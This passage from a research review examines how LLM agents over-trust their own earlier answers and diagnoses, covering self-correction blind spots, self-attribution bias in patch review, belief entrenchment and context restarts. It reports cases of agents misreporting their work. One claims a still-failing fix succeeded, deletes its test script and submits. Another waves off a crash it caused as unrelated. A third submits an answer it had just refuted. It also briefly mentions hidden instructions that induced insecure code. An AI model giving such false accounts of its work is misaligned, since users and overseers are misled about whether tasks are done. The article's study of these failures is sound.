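| Opposing advice only | 39.2% | 85.0% |
| Invented cities, with every latitude listed in the prompt | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Visible answer credited to another model | 33.2% | 31.3% |

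Seeing its answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave it no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to think better of an option after choosing it. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and o1-preview were also more likely to keep their answers when they could see them.

The questions about invented cities test whether the bias arises simply because text in the context outweighs what the model learned in training. This does not seem to be the cause, because the bias remained when all the relevant facts were in the context. The model might also have copied its old answer without rereading the question. To check this, the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and sometimes swapped its correct answer for the wrong one. The model abandoned the wrong answer 74.5% of the time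 and its own correct answer only 8.8% of the time, so it was evidently rereading the question.

The last row of the table gives the most direct evidence on whether authorship matters. The bias disappeared when the prompt credited the visible answer to another model of similar size. A model reasoning well would do the reverse, giving some weight to another model's answer as a second opinion and no extra weight to its own, which adds nothing to what it already knows. The result also counts against the idea that a model mistakes its own sentence for an expert's, because an answer from another competent source should then influence it too.

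### The same models overreact to criticism

A simple story of stubbornness does not fit the rest of the data. Suppose a model has confidence *p* in its answer, and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should become

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

If the model's initial confidence is *p* = 0.8 and the opposing advice has accuracy *a* = 0.7, its confidence should fall to 0.63, so it should keep its answer. But when the first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell by 2.58 times the correct amount on average. In this example, that would lower its confidence to 0.37 and make it switch. Supporting advice raised its confidence by 1.1 times the correct amount. Even when the prompt described the opposing advice as 50% accurate, which is no better than a coin toss, the model usually switched unless its confidence in its first answer was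 above 0.77.

When the model could see its own answer, opposing advice also had about twice the effect it should have had, after Kumaran and colleagues adjusted for the confidence boost from seeing the answer. The two biases nearly cancelled, leaving the model slightly overconfident, by 0.086 on average, whereas it was underconfident by 0.30 when the answer was hidden. An agent can therefore look sensibly cautious after a challenge even though it has given too much weight to both its own answer and the criticism.

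For a self-reinforcing diagnosis, it matters whether a visible claim changes how the model interprets later evidence. Kumaran and colleagues found no sign that supporting advice gained extra weight when the answer was hidden. When the answer was visible, confidence was already mostly above 0.9, so it had too little room to rise for them to detect any extra weight. Their experiment therefore shows that a visible answer inflates confidence, but not that it distorts how the model interprets later evidence. Advice also differs from a failed test, which contradicts a diagnosis without anyone disagreeing. Gemini underreacted to a TypeError that undermined its whole account of astropy.

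Newer models differ widely in how they respond to criticism. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 11 commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on short moral dilemmas. Sometimes the user stated the opposite opinion, and sometimes only disputed the answer. How far a model moved under one kind of pressure barely predicted how far it moved under the other. GPT-5-mini changed its verdict 38.1 percentage points more often when the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion than when the user did not push back, while a mild dispute added only 4.7 points. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the dispute had the larger effect, 21.7 points compared with 13.1 for the opposing opinion. Opus 5 did not move under either. The models mostly answered without visible reasoning, which may have made some of them easier to sway.

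A model that changes its answer under pressure is sometimes correcting a mistake. In arithmetic, where the correct answer is known, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without writing out any work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that giving in and self-correction rise and fall together when a model has too little space to finish reasoning. With enough space, they no longer do, and self-correction becomes the larger effect. This fits the sessions at Anthropic in which a user's doubt led the agent to check its claims.

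Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too ready to yield, but this can be only part of the explanation. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) followed 30 open models through 741 training checkpoints. Most of the models already yielded to a user's opinion before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. That later training sometimes increased this tendency and sometimes reduced it.

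### The blind spot and the word "Wait"

A model may also leave its own error uncorrected because it never starts to check it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the planted text is "The answer is 3." The model corrected this text when it appeared in the user's message, but ended its turn without comment when it appeared in the model's own reply.

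Tsui measures the difference as a self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error appears in its own reply instead of a user's message. A model that corrects 80 of 100 errors in a user's message but only 28 of the same errors in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-weight models that do not reason at length before answering. The errors ranged from trivial slips to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. The models clearly had much of the knowledge they needed, because they could correct the same errors in a user's message.

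Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no further training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer 4.5% of the time without the added word and 79.3% of the time with "Wait". With thinking turned on, it reached the right answer 89.4% of the time. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and a few were slightly better at correcting their own errors than the user's.

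Tsui traces the difference largely to training examples. The typical example in several common collections for training ordinary assistants contained no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Tsui then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, nearly all outside mathematics, and the model's blind spot on mathematics and simple questions shrank by 76%. This suggests that the model learned a general habit of correcting itself, since the examples taught it little of the relevant mathematics.

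A model can show the blind spot without judging its answer leniently, because the most natural continuation after a complete answer is often to stop, and a model that stops has not judged the answer at all. The two conditions also differ both in authorship and in whether the model is continuing an unfinished reply or starting a new one. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these differences and therefore limits the claim to the role a text has in the conversation. A debugging agent begins a new turn after every command, so it may be less prone to this failure than a model in the middle of a reply.

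Planted errors also exaggerate how much it matters in practice whether an error is attributed to the model or the user, because many are easy to see and the model may never make them itself. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and failed to correct, then presented them as the user's. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of these, so they knew enough to catch at least that share. They still missed around nine in ten, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. A false diagnosis is also a mistake the model made itself, so presenting it as the user's may often achieve little.

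### Naming an error and getting past it

*The Self-Correction Illusion* offers a different explanation for the blind spot, based on how a claim's source is labelled. In its experiments, a wrong claim was left in the model's thoughts and repeated word for word in a message labelled as coming from a user, a tool or a memory store. The model was then always told to look for errors. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels significantly increased how often the model openly rejected the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

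With the instruction alone, Qwen2.5-72B openly rejected the claim in 16.7% of arithmetic cases. Repeating the claim inside plain brackets or tags that named no source raised the rate to 33–40%, and presenting the claim as a memory raised it to 70%. Nearly half of the gain came from setting the claim apart from the surrounding text. Telling the model that its thoughts might contain errors did not help. The paper concludes that the model can check the claim but has no practice in treating its own thinking as something it can reject.

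The paper argues that "Wait" is incidental, since a user message that repeated the claim worked about as well without the word. This does not refute Tsui's result, because Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own unfinished reply, where it makes stopping less natural, not in a user message. Tsui also found, in two small models, that "Wait" barely changed the internal activity that distinguishes the model's text from the user's. There are probably at least two ways to trigger a correction.

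Counting only open rejections misses cases where a model corrects an error silently. The models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, and relabelling had no clear effect on their final answers in the main experiment. A silent correction is enough for a sum, but in a debugging session the unrejected claim stays in the context, and the agent may rely on it again ten turns later. The study used only 30 tasks per combination and no debugging tasks, so it is unknown whether relabelling helps in debugging.

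### Code reviews by the author

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested a task closer to a debugging agent's work. A model wrote a patch for a real software issue and then rated how likely the patch was to be correct. In the baseline, the model rated the patch in a new conversation, with the patch in a user's message. In the other conditions, it rated the patch in the same reply that contained it, or in a new reply with the patch in its previous turn. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests.

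The researchers measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with a score called AUROC. Take one patch that passes the tests and one that fails, both at random. The score is the probability that the passing one has the higher rating, with ties counting as half:

| Where the model rated the patch | Rating its own patches | Rating another model's patches |
|---|---|---|
| New conversation, patch from a user | 0.99 | – |
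| Previous assistant turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same assistant turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The middle column shows GPT-5 rating its own patches, and the last shows Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's patches as if they were its own. GPT-5 confused a good patch with a bad one in about 1% of pairs when it rated them in a new conversation, and in about 11% when it rated its work immediately. Most of the inflation occurred in ratings of wrong patches, where an agent most needs an accurate review. In another test, where hidden instructions had led models to write insecure code, the biased format made approval five times as likely in one setting. More room to reason did not consistently help.

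These comparisons keep the patch and the reviewing model the same, so they rule out the explanation that the model cannot detect the flaw, since GPT-5 could detect it in a new conversation. They are also the main evidence for hiding the earlier conversation from the reviewer, though Khullar and colleagues did not study long sessions with many turns.

Telling a model that it had written a patch had almost no effect on its rating of the patch. When the patch appeared in a user's message, ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt credited it to the model, to another model or to nobody. Ratings were inflated when the patch appeared in the model's own turn, most of all when the model really had written it. This seems to conflict with Kumaran and colleagues, who removed the bias with a statement about authorship. Both results make sense if a model treats a patch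 as its own because of where it appears in the conversation, and a statement about authorship can stop this but not cause it.

The leniency appears only when the model wrote the text itself and the text is in its own turn, which suggests that the model recognises its writing in some way, as G. and Lindsey found for large assistant models. But the pattern varies between tasks. Some models underrated the risk of planted computer actions that they had not chosen. When Khullar and colleagues presented answers to ethical questions as a model's own, seven of ten models judged them more harshly on average.

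*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) suggests that leniency depends more on the content being judged than on who wrote it. Models approved about as many of their own answers immediately after giving them as they did when acting as outside judges who could see the same reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made a large difference. A persuasive chain of reasoning can therefore mislead a reviewer who did not write it, so a debugging agent's detailed but wrong explanation might also convince a different agent that reviews it.

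Self-attribution bias also differs from self-preference, in which a model ranks its own work above that of other people or models. Self-preference compares different texts, so a model may rank its own text first because that text is better or in a style the model favours. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical conversations, models ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did at every length from two to eight turns. Yet Opus gave its own conversations lower scores than outside judges gave them. It could still rank itself near the top because it scored the others strictly too.

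### Sycophancy toward oneself?

In one test, Khullar and colleagues have a model rate the options in a multiple-choice question, pick one and rate them all again. They call the result "self-sycophancy" if the chosen option's rating rises more than the other options' ratings do when the researchers present those options as the choice. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) uses the term differently, for a model that plays a political partisan by following its stereotype of partisans and neglecting the information in the prompt.

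A model's leniency towards its own earlier output only loosely resembles ordinary sycophancy. A sycophantic model shifts towards a user's view without new evidence, but no one in a debugging session asks the agent to agree with its earlier diagnosis. Kumaran and colleagues also argue that sycophancy alone cannot explain their results, because it would not make a model stick to its own answer when it can see that answer. "Self-attribution bias" is a better name for inflated ratings because it describes the measurement without suggesting that the model is trying to please anyone.

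Besides leniency, there are three main explanations for why a model sticks with an earlier claim. It may hold on to the claim because it chose it (commitment), adjust later answers to fit earlier ones (consistency), or simply continue the text, as a text predictor would, without evaluating the claim (continuation).

If models become committed to their own conclusions, they should hold a position they reached themselves more firmly than one somebody planted. Huang and Zhang tested this with moral verdicts that a model gave in only a minority of attempts. When such a verdict was planted without reasons, the model switched to its usual verdict at 53% of the rate expected if it had ignored the earlier one. The figure fell to about 40% when the planted verdict came with reasons the model had written on request, and it was 42% when the model's own spontaneous text was used. Whether the model had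 reached the verdict itself therefore seems to have mattered little, while the presence of reasons mattered more. In a related test, filler that claimed careful thought but gave no argument provided much of the protection against pushback that real reasons did.

In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted "Yes" or "No" as a model's answer to a question such as whether chess is a sport, then asked a different question about chess. The first answer influenced the second in all 22 open-weight models. In one small Qwen3 model, the direction of this influence depended on the prompt, even though the questions and their logical relations stayed the same. A planted "Yes" made a second "Yes" more likely for 12% of question pairs with a prompt requesting survey answers, and for 81% with a prompt describing a helpful assistant. Armstrong found no such reversal in the internal workings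 of five other models, so this is an exception, but it shows that an earlier answer can influence a model without making it more consistent.

The explanations can be told apart by what each predicts and the others do not:

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy toward oneself | Saying "you wrote this" raises the rating, wherever the text stands | Khullar and colleagues found almost no effect |
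| Commitment | A claim the model chose holds more firmly than the same kind of claim planted in its turn | Khullar and colleagues found more bias for a model's own patches; Huang and Zhang found little difference for verdicts |
| Consistency | A claim shifts answers to other questions in the direction that fits it | Armstrong found shifts, but one model's direction depended on the prompt |
| Simple continuation | The model carries on from right and wrong text alike until something interrupts it | The effect of "Wait" fits; the even-number test by Kumaran and colleagues does not |

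More than one of these mechanisms may operate in the same session. An agent might repeat "the time zone is wrong" by continuation, then rate its time-zone patch too highly because it recognises its own work. Researchers could test this by giving copies of the agent the time-zone sentence in one of three forms: in the agent's own turn and wording, in its own turn but in another model's wording, or in a tool's output. Every copy would then see the same startup warning. If the agent takes the warning as confirmation only when the sentence is in its own wording, the cause is commitment or recognition. If it does so in all three cases, the theory itself is misleading the agent, and a reviewer who hears the theory could make the same mistake.

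## How contrary evidence is missed or explained away

When the time-zone fix fails in the shop example, the agent can keep its diagnosis in three different ways:

| What goes wrong | What the agent might write after the failed test |
|---|---|
| It does not take in the result | "The test passes now, so the time zone was the cause." |
| It takes in the result, but its belief does not move | "The test still fails. I'll adjust the time-zone setting again." |
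| It absorbs the result with a new claim | "The cache must be holding the old timestamps." |

A transcript does not always show whether an agent overlooked contrary evidence or noticed it and gave it no weight. An agent that goes back to the time-zone settings without commenting on the failure may have done either.

### Results that do not register

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent running on GPT-4o that submitted a fix although its own check had just shown that the bug was still there. The bug was in a machine-learning function that estimates how likely each example is to belong to each class. When a class was very rare, some rows of the output contained only zeros. The agent edited the code and reran a script that reproduced the bug. The output still contained warnings and rows of zeros, but the agent wrote that it "now includes non-zero probabilities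 for all samples". The agent then deleted the script and submitted its work.

The researchers collected moments like this one, gave models the history up to just before the decision, and asked for the next step. GPT-4o acted as though the bug was solved, or stopped working on it, in 31.1% of these cases, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 18.5%. The coding cases came from runs in which GPT-4o had already made the mistake, so its rate of only 31.1% suggests that the misreading was partly chance. The rates are rough, because the model that graded the answers agreed with human graders only about three quarters of the time. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are also old models by now.

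Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Believing*, tried to measure what an agent believes when it overlooks something. Their agents did household tasks in a text-based simulated home. In a typical case, the agent sees a knife on the table and then writes that it still has to find one. The researchers gathered 100 such cases and asked the model a yes-or-no question about the overlooked fact before the action, between the action and its result, and after the result.

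They did not rely on the model's written answer. Let *s*(*h*, *q*) be the score the model gives to "yes" as its next word, minus the score it gives to "no", after reading the history *h* and the question *q*. Their measure of belief is

*A* = *y* × [*s*(*h*, *q*) − *s*(∅, *q*)].

The second term is the same difference calculated without the history, which removes any general leaning towards yes or no. The factor *y* is +1 if the true answer is yes and −1 if it is no, so *A* is positive when the belief is correct.

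Before the action, *A* was close to zero. After the action but before the result, it was strongly negative, which means that the agent had formed a confident and wrong expectation. The result raised *A* slightly but left it negative. Wang, Leong and colleagues call this belief inertia. A debugging agent would show the same pattern if it edited a setting, expected the test to pass, and still held that expectation after the test failed. The slight rise suggests that the model processed the result but gave it too little weight, so overlooking a result and underweighting it may differ only in degree.

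When the researchers added a plain description of the true situation to the history, the agents formed correct beliefs and completed more of the tasks. The agents could evidently act well once they had the right belief. But the description also clearly repeated the overlooked fact at the end of the context, so the improvement might have come from a better reminder. The 100 cases also can't show how common belief inertia is, because the researchers selected cases in which the agent neglected the result. Comparing them with cases in which the agent did use the result would show whether a confident expectation causes the neglect.

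Wang, Leong and colleagues then had agents write down what they expected, compare it with what they saw, and update a written summary of the situation. When DeepSeek V3.2 did this with an ordinary prompt to reason before acting, its success rate on unfamiliar household tasks rose only from 47.6% to 49.8%. A much smaller model, trained to work this way, improved from 13.7% to 45.3% on simulated science tasks. For the trained model, the summary also replaced most of the history, so the comparison step may not account for all of the improvement.

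### Beliefs that move the way they already lean

Someone who reasons well cannot expect a test to raise their confidence on average. Suppose the agent gives its time-zone diagnosis a probability of 0.8 and plans a test. The test will print a certain message with probability 0.9 if the diagnosis is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, so the message will appear with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If it appears, the agent's confidence should rise to 0.72 / 0.78, or about 0.92. If it does not, confidence should fall to 0.08 / 0.22, or about 0.36. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the average is still 0.8, because the possible fall is larger than the possible rise but less likely.

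Statisticians call this the martingale property. If *b* is the belief before the evidence and Δ*b* is the change, then

E[Δ*b* | *b* = *p*] = 0 for every *p*.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use the property to detect belief entrenchment, a tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean, whatever the evidence. They fit a straight line through many cases,

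Δ*b* = β₁*b* + β₀ + error,

and take the slope β₁ as the score. A slope of zero is what good reasoning should produce, and a positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low beliefs tend to fall. Here is an invented example with four diagnoses:

| Belief before | Belief after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| 0.4 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.62 | +0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.86 | +0.06 |

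The slope is the sum of (Δ*b* − mean change)(*b* − mean belief), divided by the sum of (*b* − mean belief)², which is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. Anyone who knew only the starting beliefs could have predicted every change. Real evidence might have justified the change in any single row, so the score is meaningful only across many cases.

He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and on whether a conference should accept a research paper. GPT-4o read each model's reasoning and rated the belief it expressed at each step. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for the papers and 0.103 for the opinions. Telling the models to think critically barely changed the average, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with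 no instruction.

These scores are for a single step of reasoning. If beliefs drifted away from 0.5 at the forecasting rate for 20 steps, a belief of 0.60 would reach about 0.71 with no new evidence.

A model that starts out underconfident could get a positive score without reasoning badly. The expected change in a belief is zero from the reasoner's own point of view, but a model that says 0.6 about things that are true 80% of the time should become more confident as it works through the question. If this explained the scores, higher scores should go with better forecasts, but He and colleagues found that they went with worse ones. By their fitted line, a score of zero corresponded to forecasts slightly better than answering 50% every time, and a score of 0.04 to forecasts worse than that. They did not establish the same link for the paper decisions. Random errors in GPT-4o's ratings are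 also an unlikely explanation, because they would push the score down. If GPT-4o rates a starting belief too high, the belief will seem to fall afterwards.

The main limitation for debugging is that the models received no new outside evidence as they reasoned. The score therefore measures how a model's beliefs drift while it thinks, not how strongly it resists new evidence such as a log line. The same drift could happen to an agent that thinks at length between commands. Only one of the six models, DeepSeek R1, was trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, and its step-by-step scores were positive in all nine combinations.

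### Answers that stay when the data change

To see whether an agent responds to outside evidence, researchers can change the evidence. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, did this in October with 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in individual cells. Each question came with a data file. Zhang and Li made edited versions of the files in which the evidence for the correct answer was gone, or in which the data pointed to another option, and checked each edit with a statistic they had chosen beforehand. Every run started afresh with one version. The results for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 together were:

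| What the agent received | What it did |
|---|---|
| Original data | Answered correctly in 95% of runs |
| No data | Answered correctly in 83% of runs |
| Data without the evidence | Reported that the data could not settle the question in 35% of runs, and still gave the original answer in 84% of those |
| Data with the evidence reversed | Followed the new evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30% |

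In one question, the agent, Opus 5.5, had to name the gene that identifies the cells lining blood vessels in a tendon. The researchers had deleted that gene, PECAM1, from the data. The agent reported that PECAM1 was missing but chose it anyway as "the only option left".

Something similar seems to have happened in many of the reversed runs. Agents reported that the data fully supported their answer in 84% of the runs where they followed the reversed evidence, but in only 13% of those where they kept the original answer. When they kept the original answer, they had usually noticed that the support was incomplete, although most never mentioned a conflict.

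The agents could do the analysis. In ten of the tasks, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes so that the models couldn't use prior knowledge about the genes. The Claude models then followed the reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%, and their accuracy on the original data barely changed. Codes remove other cues besides gene identity, but the result strongly suggests that prior knowledge had been overriding evidence the agents could interpret.

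That prior knowledge came from training. The agents had not stated an answer earlier in the session, so the experiment does not test self-reinforcement. Keeping the original answer was also sometimes reasonable, since a biologist who found a famous marker gene in the wrong cells would suspect the file. But even when a reversal looked biologically ordinary, agents followed it in only 67% of runs. A guess about a bug at turn 2 is usually supported by much less evidence than textbook biology, so the closer parallel is a diagnosis based on what the model remembers about a library, like Gemini's account of astropy.

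### What the coding of scientific agents shows

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, checked agents' written reasoning for evidence the agents had ignored. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, from running simulations to identifying unknown chemicals. In a sample of 626 traces (records of runs), agents ignored evidence in 68% and revised a belief after a refutation in 26%.

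Claude Sonnet 4.5 annotated the traces in two passes. It first labelled steps as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments or commitments, then drew arrows between them to show relationships, such as a test producing a piece of evidence, evidence contradicting a hypothesis, or one hypothesis replacing another. The researchers then searched the diagrams for predefined patterns. Evidence counted as ignored if no arrow led from it to anything later. A trace counted as showing revision if evidence led the agent to replace a hypothesis.

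| Share of traces with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revision after a refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction with no repair | 23% | 24% | 8% |

The 68% figure is the share of traces in which the agent ignored evidence at least once, so it doesn't measure how much of the evidence agents ignored. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best but also had the highest figure, probably in part because it ran more commands and so had more results to leave unused. The ignored evidence also need not have contradicted the agent's hypothesis. The 26% figure includes traces in which nothing refuted the hypothesis, so it is not the rate at which agents respond to refutations.

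The coding method probably also missed some links. The coder read short stretches of each trace and was told to leave out an arrow when in doubt. A missing arrow makes evidence look ignored. Three experts reviewed 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of the coder's labels, but reviewing existing labels catches wrong arrows more reliably than missing ones.

One published example shows how the coding can miss a silent correction. GPT-4o was setting up a simulation of silicon and mistook a folder for a file, which caused an error. A later version of the script names a file inside that folder, so the agent had corrected the path without announcing it, but Ríos-García and colleagues present the mistake as a belief that the agent never revised. After the correction, the simulation lost all its atoms, and the agent blamed the heating rate.

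The harness may have contributed to the neglect. When the context was full, the harness cut older messages to 100 characters, except those the agent had written. An early test result could therefore shrink to a fragment while the agent's interpretation of it remained in full. In a debugging session, a false diagnosis would then stay in the context after the evidence against it had been cut.

The same researchers also started new runs by replaying steps from failed ones. In the procedural tasks, such as building a prediction model, this barely changed the success rate. A bad start does not always reinforce itself, at least where the next steps are clear.

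### New claims that absorb the contradiction

Of the three failures, explaining away a contradiction with a new claim is the easiest to recognise in a transcript, because the agent writes the claim down. In another run from *MIRAGE-Bench*, an agent had to make a program print a warning when a calculation failed to settle on an answer. The agent's test script printed the warning and then crashed with an IndexError, which means the program had looked for an item beyond the end of a list. The agent's own edit had caused the crash, but the agent wrote that the error was "unrelated to our warning addition and might be a separate bug", and submitted its work.

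The agent claimed without evidence that the crash was a separate bug, which let it treat its work as finished. Gemini did the same when it suggested that other code might have replaced a function while the program was running.

The clearest case in Ríos-García and colleagues comes from chemistry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trying to identify a molecule from its spectrum and thought it was an isopropyl ester. It simulated that compound's spectrum for comparison. One signal came from six hydrogen atoms in the simulation but only three in the real data. The agent correctly concluded, "So this isn't isopropyl ester". Two messages later, it wrote that simulations "are approximations and can have errors" and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer. This was a poor excuse because, although a simulation can put a signal in slightly the wrong place, the number of hydrogens follows directly from the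 proposed structure.

Good investigators also explain away results, and they are sometimes right. In one of their reversed files, Zhang and Li had switched the values so that RHO, a gene known for its activity in the eye's rod cells, appeared mostly in cone cells. Sonnet 5 wrote that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and kept its answer, rods. It was right about the file, but Zhang and Li object that agents were suspicious only of data that contradicted the expected answer.

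Probability gives a way to separate a fair explanation from a rescue. An added claim has a cost, which depends on how likely it was before the awkward result. Suppose the agent gives the time-zone diagnosis 0.8, and the chance that a cache is holding old timestamps is 0.05. If the diagnosis is right, the test should still fail after the fix only if there is such a cache. If the diagnosis is wrong, the test will almost certainly still fail. The probability of the diagnosis after the failure should then be

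(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.04 / 0.24 ≈ 0.17.

The cache explanation remains possible, but the diagnosis that depends on it has gone from likely to unlikely. An agent makes the mistake when it assumes the cache is to blame and keeps the probability of the diagnosis at 0.8. If the shop's cache were known to be troublesome, so that the cache explanation had a probability of 0.5, the diagnosis should fall only to 0.67. By the same reasoning, it was reasonable for Sonnet 5 to suspect the file, because a labelling error is far more likely than a mistake in such well-established biology.

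Nobody has measured how often agents rescue a diagnosis in this way. The closest figure is from the trace study, which found contradictions without repair in 8% to 24% of traces, depending on the model. That figure includes every contradiction the agent left unresolved, whether it wrote an excuse or simply moved on. Ríos-García and colleagues also found that the agent kept its hypothesis and changed its tests in 4% to 17% of traces. They call this an ad hoc rescue in one place and list it among the productive patterns in another. Both can be correct, since an agent may change a test because it was badly designed or just because the result contradicted its hypothesis.

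### Lack of ability, or no stated alternatives?

Models can weigh evidence very well when a problem is fully specified. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) showed this by asking models to identify which of eight types an invented protein belonged to, using results from up to six experiments. The prompt gave the starting probability of each type and the distributions that determined how likely each result was. Recent models that reasoned before answering came very close to the exact probabilities, however many results they had seen. Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as an exact calculation did. Without reasoning, the same models did badly.

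In a harder version with no simple formula for the answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation but could not run one, so it sometimes made up the output. With access to Python, it wrote a working simulation and again matched the ideal calculation. It also had a working terminal in the astropy session, so its failures there are hard to attribute to an inability to update on evidence.

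A debugging session lacks almost everything that made the calculation possible in the protein task. Nobody lists the possible causes, gives them starting probabilities or says how likely a log line is under each. An agent that has written down only one diagnosis has nothing to compare it with. If that diagnosis is a time-zone fault, the agent can confirm that a startup warning fits it. But the warning appears in every run, so it is no more likely under a time-zone fault than under another cause and doesn't help to distinguish between them.

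Some evidence suggests that agents treat the same data differently when an alternative is stated. Zhang and Li repeated their experiment with an added option to answer that the data were insufficient. When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents chose this option in 57% of runs, and credit for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%. Agents never chose it when the data were intact. The option helped much less when the evidence was reversed, with credit for the original answer falling only from 30% to 21%.

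A model that has to answer at once can use evidence poorly even when it has complete information. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had open-weight models play simple games against an opponent with a fixed strategy. The prompt contained the rules, the payoffs and every earlier move, but the model had to reply with a single letter. They trained a simple program to read the model's estimate of the opponent from its internal activity. In four of five comparisons, this estimate was more accurate than the one the model gave when asked, but over long games it moved away from what the evidence warranted. The models also made poor use of it, since choosing the best move for the internal estimate would have raised their winnings in about 95% of games. Such a program can detect information that the model never uses as a belief, but the gap between what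 a model registers and what it does is consistent with the agent that reports a missing gene and names it anyway.

This evidence mostly counts against a general inability to update. Recent models can do the calculation if they have room to reason and the problem states what to compare. A direct test would give the same agent the same bug with and without a written list of causes, but no one has run that experiment yet.

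A list would bring its own difficulty because the agent would have to write it. Filbry and colleagues also had models play Twenty Questions with animals, keeping and extending their own lists of candidates as they played. Reasoning helped a lot, but the best model stayed mostly consistent for only about ten questions. If the true cause is not on the list, correct arithmetic can lead the agent from one false diagnosis to another. Suppose the shop agent lists only a time-zone fault, at 0.7, and a cache fault, at 0.3, and omits the real cause, a date range that ends a day early. The time-zone fix then fails, with the same 0.05 chance of such a failure if the time zone was to blame. The probability of a cache fault rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.035), or about 0.90, while that of the real cause stays at zero.

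## Clearing or editing the session's history

If a false claim in the context distorts how an agent reads later evidence, removing the claim should help. A harness can do this in four ways, and each costs the agent something:

| Method | What the agent still reads | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full restart | The original task | All its test results, and its knowledge of which ideas failed |
| Dropping its own replies | The user's messages | Its correct conclusions and sometimes the results of its commands |
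| Removing only the faulty part | Everything else | Little, if the harness picks the right part |
| Summarising | A short account of the session | Details, and often the distinction between what it saw and what it guessed |

In the shop example, a restart after turn 4 would delete both the time-zone theory and the record of the failed fix, which is the best evidence against that theory. The agent could then notice the order from 23:30 and make the same guess again. The changed time-zone setting would also stay in place unless the harness restored it.

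### Starting again from the original task

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, measured how quickly repeated repair attempts stop paying off. A model wrote a program for a short Python exercise, and whenever the program failed its tests, the model saw the errors and tried again. Adnan and Kuhn fitted the yield of successive attempts to an exponential curve,

*E*(*t*) = *E*₀e^(−λ*t*),

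where *E*(*t*) is the effectiveness of attempt *t*, *E*₀ is the effectiveness at the start and λ is the rate of decay. Effectiveness has fallen by θ percent after

*t*_θ = ln(100 / (100 − θ)) / λ

attempts, and they restart the model at that point, rounded up to a whole attempt. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, for example, has a λ of 0.97. Its effectiveness halves after 0.7 attempts and falls by 80% after 1.7, so the restart comes after one attempt or two, depending on the threshold. The index itself consists of four numbers: *E*₀, λ, the restart point and a measure of how well the curve fits.

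A restart deletes the conversation and gives the model only the original exercise. Every run had six attempts in total, with or without a restart. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Share of exercises solved | No restart | Restart after a 50% fall | Restart after an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 84.1% | 92.1% | 90.2% |
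| Mistral | 54.3% | 62.8% | 57.3% |
| Codestral | 89.0% | 88.4% | 91.5% |
| Phi-4 | 93.3% | 93.9% | 96.3% |

With the later restart, all nine models improved, by 3.5 percentage points on average. With the earlier one, seven improved and two solved one exercise fewer. The scores are now out of date, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, already solved every exercise within two attempts, which left no decay to fit.

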